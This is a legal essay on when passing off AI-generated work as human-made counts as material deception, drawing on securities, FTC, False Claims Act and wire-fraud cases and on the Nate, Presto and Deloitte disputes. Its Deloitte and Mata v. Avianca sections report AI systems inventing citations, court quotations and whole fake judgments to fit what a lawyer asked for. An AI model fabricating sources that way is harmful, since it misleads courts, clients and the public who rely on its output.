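# When undisclosed AI authorship counts as material deception

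## What makes a deception material

Undisclosed AI authorship means presenting a text or other work as human-made when an AI system produced its substance. It happens in consulting reports, court papers, journal articles, coursework, news stories and novels. Some cases are fraud, others break the rules of a court or university, and some harm nobody. American law separates the falsehoods that count from those that don't by asking whether they are material. A fact is material if it is likely to matter to a reasonable person's decision, or if the speaker knows that it matters to this particular recipient. Judges developed this test in cases about share votes, property sales and government bills, decades before AI could write essays.

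A homeowner gives an AI system a page of notes about her house (the age of the roof, an old flood, the pear trees), and the system turns them into a well-written two-page letter, which she signs without changing a word. Every fact in the letter is true. She sends one copy to her insurer, which had asked about the condition of the building, and another to a writing workshop that picks its students by a sample of their prose. She sends the third to a man who is thinking of buying the house. He had told her that he deals only with sellers who write their own letters, because he thinks he can judge people by them.

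All three recipients may falsely believe that she wrote the letter. The insurer wanted to know the age of the roof and would set the same premium if it knew she hadn't written it. If they knew, the workshop would reject her application and the buyer might walk away, though most buyers wouldn't. She deceived all three in a loose sense, but the deception bears only on what the workshop and the buyer do next.

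### How much a fact has to matter

Securities lawyers take their standard wording for how important a fact must be from the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and wanted to absorb it through a share exchange. The two firms sent TSC's shareholders a joint proxy statement to inform their vote, but left out, among other things, that National's president now chaired TSC's board. An appeals court sided with Northway, a shareholder, because it treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

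The justices thought "might" was too low a bar, because managers who feared liability for omitting minor details would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. A plaintiff need not show that disclosure would have changed the vote, only that the fact would have carried actual weight in the shareholder's deliberations or, as the Court also put it, that disclosure would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information.

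Northway could not win without a trial because of the total mix of information shareholders already had. The proxy statement prominently disclosed National's 34% stake, the five National nominees among TSC's ten directors, and the jobs those nominees held at National. Given these disclosures, the missing title of chairman was not so obviously important that a judge could call it material without a trial. The justices added that the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law if the firms had hidden the stake and the five directors. Whether undisclosed AI authorship is material likewise depends on what else the audience knows. If a bank's clients all know that software drafts its morning market note, a disclosure on each note adds almost nothing. If a poet sells wedding verses as her own, and nothing else in the sale suggests that a machine wrote them, the missing fact may be most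 of what the couple would want to know.

Twelve years later, in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this standard to Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares, although its officers had been meeting with the company it eventually agreed to merge with. The appeals court held that the talks were material because they made the denials untrue. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that a false statement is not enough if the fact it conceals is "otherwise insignificant". By that reasoning, even if the homeowner had lied to her insurer and said "I wrote every word of this myself", the lie would have been immaterial.

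Basic's defenders also argued that companies have good reasons to keep early talks quiet. The Court answered that a reason for secrecy has no bearing on whether a fact matters to investors. It quoted with approval a lower court's complaint that one version of the argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". A writer might similarly defend silence about AI by arguing that prejudiced readers would rate good work lower. If they would, they care whether AI wrote the work, so the writer's reason for hiding the fact is evidence that it is material.

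For uncertain events such as a possible merger, the Court told judges to balance how likely the event is against how large it would be. Whether an AI wrote a text is already settled by the time anyone reads it, but the quality of the text can still be uncertain. Some recipients want a human author for its own sake, while others care only about errors that nobody checked for. The same balancing makes sense for the second group. For them, undisclosed AI drafting hardly matters in a party invitation but matters a good deal in a leaflet on drug doses, even if a mistake is equally likely in both.

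### Whose decision counts

The standard above concerns the reasonable investor, an imaginary person of ordinary good sense. Tort law also protects people with unusual concerns, such as the homeowner's buyer. Under section 538 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of judge-made law, a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in choosing what to do in the transaction. It is also material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that this recipient regards it as important or is likely to, even if nobody else would. Arizona courts have looked to this section for guidance, according to the practice guide *Materiality of the Representation*. The knowledge requirement limits liability under the second test. Without the phone call, the homeowner would have had no reason to suspect that her buyer was unusual, so his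 private taste could not have made her silence a wrong.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive selling in the United States, set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). What a seller says, leaves out or does is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers in that situation and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choice of a product or their conduct regarding it. If the seller aimed at a particular group, the Commission considers a reasonable member of that group, so it would read an advertisement to doctors as a doctor would. Sellers aren't responsible for outlandish misreadings, such as a few people's belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a material practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive. The FTC (2016) repeated this test in its policy on advertisements with a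 deceptive format.

In its 1983 letter, the Commission takes buyers' preferences as given. If buyers prefer a novel by a person to an equally good one by a machine, nobody has to prove the preference sensible, and the Commission cited the Restatement's remark that ordinary people care about many "more-or-less sentimental considerations". The letter also presumes that express claims are material, because firms advertise features they believe customers care about. So "written by humans" on a website is presumed material. An implied claim may need proof that it is material, such as a higher price for goods with the feature, a reliable consumer survey or credible testimony. The presumption is in slight tension with *Basic*, where denying a fact could not make it important. The difference is probably that the Commission treats the seller's claim as evidence of what buyers want, which the seller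 can rebut.

Government contractors face a stricter reading of materiality, from the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenage patient of a Massachusetts mental health clinic, died after a seizure. Her mother and stepfather learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, so the family sued under the False Claims Act, which makes people who defraud the government liable for triple damages. The appeals court thought the lapse was material because the state's rules made proper supervision a condition of payment.

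The justices disagreed with that shortcut, although they allowed the family's case to go on. Calling a term a condition of payment is relevant to materiality but does not settle it, and neither does the government's option to refuse payment. Their example was a health contract requiring American-made staplers. A contractor who uses foreign staplers has breached it, and the government may have a right to withhold money, but the breach is hardly material if officials routinely pay such bills knowing about the staplers. The best guide is what the payer does when it knows the truth. Paying in full with actual knowledge is very strong evidence against materiality, while consistently refusing to pay is evidence in favour.

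How far *Escobar* departs from *TSC* is still in dispute. Under *TSC*, a fact can be material even if disclosing it would not have changed the vote. *Escobar* called its standard "demanding" and relied on cases where the truth would have stopped the deal, but the opinion also quotes both parts of section 538 without criticism. In *Kousisis*, a later wire-fraud case, the justices described the *Escobar* requirement as resembling a but-for test, under which a fact is material only if it could change the outcome, and left the standard for wire fraud open, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out. A client who would have asked harder questions about a report had they known AI wrote it, but would still have bought it, has a case under *TSC* and a much weaker one under a but-for test.

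### When silence becomes a statement

The homeowner never told anyone that she had composed the letter; she just didn't mention the AI. Such silence is usually not fraud, and the clearest recent explanation of why is in the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that typically contains close to 3% sulphur, and a United Nations agency had adopted a rule that would cap sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5%. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by around 41%, and an investor sued under Rule 10b-5.

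A unanimous Court held that a pure omission cannot support such a claim. A pure omission is silence where the speaker has said nothing that the missing fact would correct, while a half-truth is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The Court's example is a child who has eaten a whole cake: not mentioning it to his parents is a pure omission, but telling them that he had dessert is a half-truth. *Escobar* gives two more examples of half-truths: a seller who tells a buyer about two planned roads near a property but not about a third that might cut it in half, and a job applicant whose résumé ends in "retirement" when he had gone to prison for a $12 million bank fraud. An author who thanks her copy editor and fact-checker by name, but not the AI system that wrote the chapters, is doing something similar.

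*Macquarie* also bears on institutions that require people to disclose AI use. Securities regulations arguably required Macquarie to discuss the sulphur rule, but the Court held that even a duty to disclose does not automatically make silence misleading. The regulator could still enforce its disclosure rule directly. By the same logic, a researcher who ignores a journal's AI policy and says nothing has broken the policy, and the journal can act on that, but the silence is deception only if it makes some statement misleading. The decision interprets one securities rule and does not bind journals, or even other branches of law. Congress can punish pure silence, and it did so in section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements companies file before selling shares.

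Very few texts are completely silent, however. The Court defined a pure omission as silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning, and it expressly declined to decide what counts as a statement. Circumstances can supply that meaning. In *Escobar*, the clinic's bills carried identification numbers that corresponded to job titles, and one staff member had registered as a clinical social worker without the credentials. Nobody had written that she was qualified, but the justices still treated the codes as representations because anyone who read them would probably have concluded that she was.

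A byline is a code of this sort. It tells readers who wrote the piece, so a newspaper that prints one over AI-generated text has made a representation about authorship even if it says nothing more. A declaration such as "this is my own work" is plainer because readers need no convention to understand it. Signatures are harder to interpret. On a business letter, a signature usually means that the signer stands behind the contents, and readers know that chief executives sign letters their staff drafted. Such ghostwriting, in which one person writes and another presents the work as their own by agreement, deceives nobody who understands the custom, though American courts have long disagreed about lawyers who secretly draft papers for litigants to sign. The insurer could therefore infer almost nothing from the homeowner's signature about who had composed the letter. The same signature on a writing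 sample did indicate to the workshop who had written it, because the only purpose of a sample is to show how the applicant writes.

Where the custom is unclear, someone has to find out what recipients assume. The FTC's 1983 letter describes two cases with opposite outcomes. In one, a car dealer sold nearly new used cars at close to list price without revealing how earlier users had treated them. The Commission found this misleading because some buyers would infer from the price that nothing had damaged the car's value. In the other, a firm sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, and the Commission's lawyers argued that tourists would think Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The Commission dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers believed this. An unsigned product description on a shopping site looks more like the unmarked craft goods, and any implied claim of human authorship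 weakens as people come to expect machine-written copy there.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted work

Whether a byline or declaration is false depends on what the AI did. Work is AI-generated if the system wrote the sentences, and AI-assisted if a person wrote them and the system edited, checked or made suggestions. The homeowner's letter is AI-generated even though every fact in it came from her notes. If she had written the letter herself and only asked the system to correct her spelling, it would be AI-assisted, and she could truthfully tell her buyer that she wrote it.

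Plenty of work falls between the two. She might draft a page and have the system rewrite each sentence, or ask it for an outline and write from that. The rewritten page is closer to AI-generated, because little of her phrasing survives. The prose written from the outline is hers, though someone judging the structure of an argument might reasonably object. So what the recipient is judging affects both whether "I wrote this" is false and whether the falsehood matters. The worry about trivial information in *TSC* applies here too. If every writer had to report every grammar suggestion, readers would soon stop noticing the reports that concern whole chapters.

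### The four questions

For any particular text, the doctrine comes down to four questions:

1. What did the speaker represent about authorship, whether in words, by byline or signature, or by conduct with an understood meaning?
2. Was that representation false?
3. Was it material, either to a reasonable person in the recipient's position or to this recipient as the speaker knew them?
4. What did the speaker know, and what did they gain?

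The question about knowledge stands in for scienter, the state of mind that fraud requires, which means knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is. The False Claims Act also counts deliberate ignorance. If the homeowner had misread the workshop's rules and honestly thought it accepted AI-generated samples, she would have made a false and material representation without committing fraud. The workshop could still take back her place. The definition of materiality doesn't include what the speaker gained (a fee, a grade, a seat on a course), but the gain often shows what the speaker expected the false impression to achieve.

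Reliance means acting on the representation by buying, publishing, grading or ruling. The list omits it because not every forum requires it. It is an element of a private suit under Rule 10b-5, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Basic*, but the FTC looks at whether a practice is likely to mislead and does not need to show that it misled any customer.

### Whether "reasonable person" is too vague

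The reasonable person standard may give little help to a writer trying to avoid material deception, but courts have repeatedly refused to replace it with something firmer. In *Basic*, the company wanted a rule that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The justices conceded that such a rule would be easier to follow, but rejected it because any single fact that always decides the matter will cover too much or too little. As WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* recounts, in 2011 they also rejected the drug company Matrixx's argument that reports of patients losing their sense of smell could not be material without a statistically significant link to its product. A rule that AI use becomes material once a machine has written, say, 30% of the words would face the same objection, since that 30% may be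 standard clauses in a contract or include every good line in a poem.

Courts narrow the inquiry with evidence of how the recipient, or others like it, behaved when they knew the truth. The FTC looks at price differences and surveys, and considers the seller's intended audience rather than the general public. *TSC* lets a judge declare a fact material before trial only when reasonable minds could not differ, and leaves closer questions to a jury. *Escobar* also lets a judge dismiss a weak claim early, even though materiality depends on facts. In a case described in an analysis on JD Supra, a hospital allegedly falsified patients' arrival times to raise its Medicare payments, which depended partly on how quickly it treated people. In 2020 a federal appeals court applied a three-part test of how the government would probably have reacted, held the falsification immaterial, and upheld a pretrial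 judgment for the hospital.

The method is more disciplined than the phrase "reasonable person" suggests, but its results can still surprise. Lawyers continue to argue about it, and *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) maintains that the questions the Court left open on falsity, materiality and scienter remain important a decade later. For AI authorship, materiality is hardest to judge when there is no record of how recipients behave, because they have rarely found out that a machine wrote what they bought or graded. A recipient who cares can reduce the doubt by saying so in advance, as the homeowner's buyer did in one phone call. A standard clause against AI use helps less. Under *Escobar*, a client who puts the clause in every contract but keeps paying suppliers it knows have broken it will struggle to show that the clause was material.

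## Paid work: Kousisis, Saniger and the Deloitte refund

In *Kousisis et al. v. United States*, decided in May 2025, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that a supplier who lies about who will do a job can commit a federal crime even if the job is done well. The case did not involve AI, but a client who pays for human writing and receives sound AI-generated text is in much the same position as the customer in *Kousisis*, which got good paintwork but was lied to about where the paint came from.

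### A well-painted bridge

Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, wanted to restore the Girard Point Bridge and the 30th Street Station in Philadelphia. Federal grants covered much of the cost, on condition that a share of the money went to disadvantaged businesses. These are small firms owned and run mostly by people whom federal rules class as socially and economically disadvantaged. Stamatios Kousisis, a project manager at Alpha Painting and Construction, promised that Alpha would buy about $6.4 million of painting supplies from one such firm, Markias.

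Markias supplied no paint. Alpha's real suppliers billed Markias, which added a few per cent and passed the bills on to Kousisis. He paid the suppliers' costs and the mark-up with separate cheques. Markias earned about $170,000 for this paperwork, and Alpha made a gross profit of more than $20 million. PennDOT was satisfied with the paintwork and paid for it. After the arrangement came to light, a jury convicted Kousisis and Alpha of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by lying. Kousisis received a sentence of nearly six years.

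His defence was that PennDOT had lost nothing, because the work was worth the price. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether that argument could succeed. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, rejected it and endorsed the theory of fraudulent inducement, under which using a material lie to get someone into a deal is fraud even if the victim receives goods or services worth the price. The wire fraud statute requires a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences, and it doesn't mention loss. Barrett wrote that an art collector who pays a six-figure sum for a sculpture has still "obtained" it, and Alpha had likewise obtained PennDOT's money although it gave good work in return.

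The defendants also argued that "fraud" had always implied a loss, but the majority found that in the older cases this was true of only one kind of claim. A deceived buyer who sued for damages, in the tort of deceit, had to show a financial loss because the damages were meant to make up for it. Most courts let a buyer cancel the contract without showing a loss, and prosecutors didn't have to show one to convict a seller of false pretences. In *State v. Mills* (1840), a man in Maine gave a colt and five dollars for a horse that the seller had falsely identified as "the Charley". The court upheld the seller's conviction, although he protested that his horse was just as good. An example from an Ohio court in 1876 is closer to AI authorship. The court said that a seller who passes off a picture as the work of a distinguished painter is guilty even if the picture is valuable in its own right.

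Suppose a maker of dental equipment pays a copywriter $12,000 for forty articles, under a contract that requires a person to write them. The copywriter, who never intended to write them himself, generates all forty with an AI system, checks the facts and delivers on time, and the client is pleased with them. After *Kousisis*, he can't defend himself by showing that the articles were worth $12,000. The older cases suggest that the client could cancel the contract without proving a loss, though it would have to prove one to win damages for deceit. It might have suffered a loss if it turned down an agency that openly offered AI-generated articles for $2,000, since the majority suggested that PennDOT could have suffered one by passing over a cheaper bid.

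The theory covers only lies told to obtain money or property. It doesn't cover a contractor who tricks the state into issuing a gaming licence, because a licence isn't the state's property. It probably doesn't cover a writer who lies about using AI to get an unpaid guest column, but it may cover one who lies to win a research grant. The theory also doesn't treat the truth itself as property. In *Ciminelli* (2023), the Court had refused to treat information that someone needs for a business decision as property that a liar can steal. The dental firm is a victim because it paid $12,000, and not knowing who wrote the articles would not be enough to make it one.

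### Did the promise matter to PennDOT?

Kousisis's lawyers conceded that a buyer can be a fraud victim without losing money if the seller delivers "something different from what was promised". Barrett replied that anything differs from what was promised if the promise is described precisely enough. The buyer in Maine got an animal, a horse and a sound horse, as promised, and the deal was a fraud only because he didn't get the horse called the Charley. The dental firm's purchase can likewise be described as forty articles, forty accurate articles or forty articles by a human being. The majority relied on materiality to separate criminal lies from everyday ones, but it left open the test for materiality in wire fraud because Kousisis and Alpha had never disputed that their lies were material.

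Surprisingly, the defendants favoured the looser test from the Restatement, while the government wanted a stricter one, under which a lie must go to the "essence of the bargain". Presumably the defendants wanted to show that materiality would screen out few lies, so the law also needed a loss requirement, and the government wanted to reassure the justices that it would screen out many. Norton Rose Fulbright's note on the ruling, *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud*, calls the law of materiality "deeply unsettled". Three justices wrote separately, and they would look for quite different things in the copywriter's contract.

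Justice Thomas joined the whole majority opinion but doubted that Alpha's lies were material. The contracts were for repairing bridges, but they ran to more than a thousand pages and covered everything from American steel to convict labour. In his view, the supplier rule made no difference to the finished work. PennDOT had to deduct money for late or poor work, whereas breaking the supplier rule only "may" have led to termination of the contract. Thomas also cited reports of widespread fraud in the programme, which could suggest that the government knew many contractors broke the rule and paid them anyway. He thought the programme might be unconstitutional, since it presumed disadvantage largely on the basis of race and sex, and he doubted that a reasonable person would attach importance to an unlawful term.

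On this approach the copywriter has a good argument. The dental firm wants articles that bring customers to its website, and the AI-generated ones do that. If the contract cuts the fee for late or inaccurate articles but attaches no price to the promise of human writing, that also suggests the promise was peripheral. Thomas's point about widespread fraud could help the copywriter more each year, as more clients assume that their suppliers use AI and renew the contracts anyway. His constitutional point doesn't apply here, because clients may lawfully ask for human prose. For some commissions, though, human authorship is close to the essence of the bargain. A publisher who buys a memoir of growing up on a fishing boat is paying for a person's own account of that childhood.

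Justice Sotomayor thought the lies were plainly material, even under the government's stricter test, and she relied largely on the contracts. Of their seventeen warranties, only the supplier rule came with a statement that breaking it was a material breach that could end the contract. PennDOT had used a phase of the bidding to confirm that contractors had a qualifying partner, and it demanded documents throughout the projects. The federal grants depended on compliance, and PennDOT risked sanctions if it ran the programme in bad faith. She also pointed out that Kousisis was unlikely to have built such an elaborate scheme to hide something PennDOT didn't care about. She rejected Thomas's point about widespread fraud because people often label a term as material when they fear that the other side will ignore it.

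A sentence about human writing buried in the dental firm's standard terms would therefore count for little. The firm would have a much stronger case if it had singled out the promise, asked bidders how they wrote, and required a signed statement with each invoice. Its case would be stronger still if it had promised its own customers human-written articles, because it would then risk consequences of its own, as PennDOT did.

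Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the majority's reasoning was too broad. She wanted to distinguish lies about the thing sold from lies that merely help to sell it. A Yankees fan who is tricked into buying Mets tickets has been cheated even if the tickets cost the same. She would not have decided the case of a used-car salesman who invents a rival buyer but describes the car truthfully. A copywriter who falsely says that three other clients are waiting is like the salesman, but one who sells AI-generated text as human writing is like the ticket seller, because he has lied about the thing sold.

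Justice Gorsuch feared that the ruling would turn harmless lies into crimes. He imagined a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction from the parents who hire her, then does an excellent job. Her lie would matter to reasonable parents, and they paid her because of it. The majority wrote in a footnote that a victim is injured when a lie he considers material leads him to part with property on terms he would otherwise have refused. If that is enough, Gorsuch wrote, the babysitter could face up to 20 years in prison. He would keep an older requirement that the victim received something other than what the liar promised. He agreed with the other justices that PennDOT did not have to show a financial loss.

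That requirement gives the copywriter little protection on these facts. Gorsuch voted to uphold the convictions because PennDOT had bargained for projects that used disadvantaged firms and hadn't got them. The dental firm bargained for articles by a person and hasn't got them either. Gorsuch's view would matter more if the contract asked only for forty accurate articles and the copywriter lied when the client asked on the phone whether he used AI. Gorsuch gives the example of a job applicant who fibs on a résumé and then does the work exactly as promised, which he considers a lie without an injury. Under the majority's approach, the outcome would depend on whether a jury found the copywriter's lie material.

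The majority answered that materiality is an objective standard, while whether someone "got exactly what he paid for" is often subjective. Gorsuch replied that his test is objective too, since it asks what the victim could reasonably expect from everything the parties said to each other. He seems right that the two tests raise the same difficulty. The horse's name mattered only if the buyer wanted that particular horse rather than any sound one, and under either test a judge has to work that out from the parties' dealings. A client who cares about human authorship can make the judge's task easier by writing it into the description of what it is buying and paying less for anything else. That would satisfy Gorsuch and Sotomayor and answer most of Thomas's doubts.

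### When people do the machine's work

The leading prosecution over a false claim about AI involves the reverse situation, in which human work was allegedly passed off as AI. Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to buy things from any retailer's website with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, sued him over the same conduct. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were entering them by hand.

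In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. He answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, excluding problems like declined cards, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target shoppers and sites. According to the complaint, people were then completing virtually every order. The fund invested $4 million that April, a few days after another fund invested the same amount. In June 2021, as Nate was raising about $34 million more, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that month. The SEC also alleges that he had engineers standing by during demonstrations and kept a "VIP" list of potential investors so that staff could complete their test orders quickly. After a news report raised doubts in June 2022, the next funding round failed.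 Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost almost everything.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives a similar account in its announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. It adds that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the figure was a trade secret. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. By early summer 2026, according to *The First Real Test* by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, he had pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for November 5. The SEC's case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain, and its first conference was due on June 26. Quinn Emanuel regards Saniger's as the first case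 over AI claims to head for trial, since companies had settled the earlier ones without admitting or denying the allegations.

One of those settlements involved Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) is best known for reporting that 70% of orders needed a human agent, but that figure applies only to an advanced version that Presto began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023. The original version of Presto's own technology, in use from September 2022, turned the customer's speech into text, and agents in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. While that was the only version of its own technology in service, Presto told investors in five filings that its product eliminated "human order taking".

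Presto also reported that its system completed more than 95% of orders without intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. An executive warned colleagues in January 2023 that the company was quoting such figures to investors even though the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law and imposed no fine, taking into account its financial condition and cooperation. The main charge required only negligence, so the order doesn't establish that anyone at Presto meant to deceive.

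### Who did the work, or what it cost

Both cases treat the use of human labour as a material fact because of what it implies about the technology. According to the SEC, Saniger's claims about neural networks would have shaped investors' understanding of "how advanced and scalable the relevant technology was". An app that needs a worker for each purchase has to hire more people as it grows, while working software could handle ten times the orders at little extra cost. The SEC's complaint also contrasts the more advanced AI that investors had heard about with the bots that Nate began using in late 2021 to complete many purchases. No person typed in those orders, but the bots could handle only the websites they had been trained on.

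If Nate's workers had been free, instant and available in any number, investors would have had little reason to care about them. They would still have learned that the founder was a liar, but under *Basic* a lie isn't material just because it is a lie. The drive-through case is similar. Presto's investors needed to know about the agents in the Philippines, and the restaurants probably did too, since they were buying a system that depended on those agents. Drivers had less reason to care, since they got their food whether a person or software took the order.

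One part of the Presto order is closer to a question of authorship. Until September 2022, every unit Presto had in service ran on technology owned by another firm, Hi Auto, while Presto referred to "our technology" in its filings. The SEC found this materially misleading, although the units worked no worse for running on another firm's technology. Its evidence of materiality was again commercial. Employees of an investment bank had asked whether Presto could keep serving its largest voice customer if the supplier left, and an asset manager had told Presto that investors would walk away if they discovered late that it had no patented technology.

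*Kousisis* is better evidence that a buyer can care about a worker's identity for its own sake, because the source of the paint made no difference to the bridge. But even PennDOT had federal grants at stake, and the defendants conceded materiality. Sotomayor gave the most detailed argument in the case that the supplier's identity was material, but she wrote only for herself. No court in these cases has ruled, on a disputed record, that a worker's identity matters when cost and quality are the same.

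Many clients who object to hidden AI may do so for the same reasons as the investors. The dental firm paid $300 an article, and it might have paid $50 had it known the copywriter used AI. A content agency that boasts of forty staff writers and secretly uses AI has misled its investors in much the same way as Saniger allegedly did. Even if AI raises the agency's profits, the deception matters to investors because any competitor with the same software can undercut it.

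Earlier cases over AI claims fit this pattern. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 for advertising AI forecasting that the SEC said they didn't have, according to Quinn Emanuel. The firm also describes the case of Kubient, whose software supposedly used AI to detect fake views of online advertisements. Its chief executive claimed test results for which there was no data, pleaded guilty in a criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Private investors filed sixteen class actions over AI claims in 2025, up from seven in 2023. Rezan Bilge Nisli, in an April 2026 post for a law journal, points out that materiality is easy to see when a claim is as specific as Saniger's percentages, and much harder when a company has merely exaggerated how much its AI does. It would also be hard to establish against an agency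 that advertises "human-led" writing, since the phrase could mean only that a person checked the spelling or glanced at the finished page.

### The Deloitte refund

The best-known dispute over AI in a paid report never reached a court. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the automated penalties in the country's welfare system and published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the works it cited didn't exist and alerted the press. The Associated Press reported that October that he had found up to 20 errors, including a book wrongly attributed to a law professor at his university. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

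The July version did not mention AI. On October 3 the department published a corrected version that removed the false references and disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system from Azure OpenAI. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that some footnotes and references had been incorrect, but that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Deloitte said that it had resolved the matter with its client. The errors look like hallucinated citations, which are references that an AI system invents, but the firm never said whether AI had produced them.

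On the public record, the refund was for mistakes. The case for concealment is weaker than the headlines suggested, partly because, according to the disclosure, the AI tools were licensed by the department and hosted in its own cloud account. Someone there had presumably arranged Deloitte's access, but the officials who received the report may not have known that AI had written some of its text. The firm's name on the cover was also a weak representation about authorship, since clients know that teams of unnamed consultants write these reports. The footnotes were much stronger representations because each implied that a source existed and that someone had consulted it, and a government reviewing penalties against welfare recipients needs its court quotations to be real.

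By the reasoning in *Escobar*, the best evidence of what mattered to the department is how it acted once it learned the truth. It took back one instalment, let Deloitte keep the rest of the fee and kept the report in use. That suggests it could accept AI in the drafting once the references were right. The evidence is imperfect because the public learned about the AI only after the errors had become a scandal, so nobody can tell how the department would have reacted to the AI alone. If every footnote had been sound, Rudge would have had nothing to report, and the July version would probably still be on the department's website with no mention of AI.

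## Court filings that cite cases that do not exist

Deloitte lost part of its fee over errors that included an invented court quotation. Lawyers who put similar inventions into court papers face fines, and in November 2026 Ohio's highest court suspended one lawyer indefinitely. In the best-known cases, judges punished lawyers for filing things they hadn't checked rather than for using AI itself, and were harsher on those who then lied or refused to explain.

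### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury that he said a metal serving cart caused on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows only two years to sue. Mata's lawyers replied that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit, but several of the court decisions they cited in support did not exist.

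In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel traced the invented cases to ChatGPT. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, for "specific holdings" and for more cases, and ChatGPT made up decisions to fit. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

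The lawyers then made more false statements to the judge about the cases and their own work. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of the decisions. Mata's lawyers withdrew nothing. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on holiday, when it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca eventually submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written and described them as what an unnamed "online database" made available. The text of "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" starts as a claim over the death of one Varghese and becomes a complaint by another, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight from Bangkok. "Petersen v. Iran Air" cites itself as a precedent. Schwartz did not admit until May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT. Even then he wrote that he had used it to "supplement" his research, when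 it was the only source of his substantive arguments.

How much Schwartz knew on March 1 is unclear. He testified that he had looked for the full Varghese decision and could not find it, but he may have been describing a later search, and he insisted he had never imagined that ChatGPT could invent a case. There is less doubt about the later statements, because Castel found that LoDuca knew his holiday excuse was false and that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whom ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake opinions.

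Castel opens his opinion by saying that lawyers properly get help from junior colleagues, students and databases, and that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. But two of the later falsehoods concerned authorship. LoDuca's excuse hid the fact that Schwartz had written the filing, and Schwartz's word "supplement" understated what ChatGPT had contributed. These facts would matter little to a judge in an ordinary lawsuit, but Castel was by then trying to find out how the fake cases had reached him.

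### Rule 11 and Rule 3.3

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal claims have support in existing law or in a reasonable argument for changing the law. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, so sincere belief in a fake case is no defence if a reasonable check would have exposed it. Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. Judges don't punish a lawyer merely for an honest mistake about the law, but Castel reasoned that a fake opinion isn't "existing law", so nobody can reasonably argue from it.

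Lawyers are also bound by their state's ethics rules, which are mostly based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Model Rule 3.3 covers honesty towards courts, and New York and Ohio use identical wording for its paragraph on false statements. That paragraph forbids lawyers to tell a court anything about the facts or the law that they know is untrue. It also forbids them to knowingly leave uncorrected a "false statement of material fact or law" that they made earlier. The word "material" appears only in the part about corrections.

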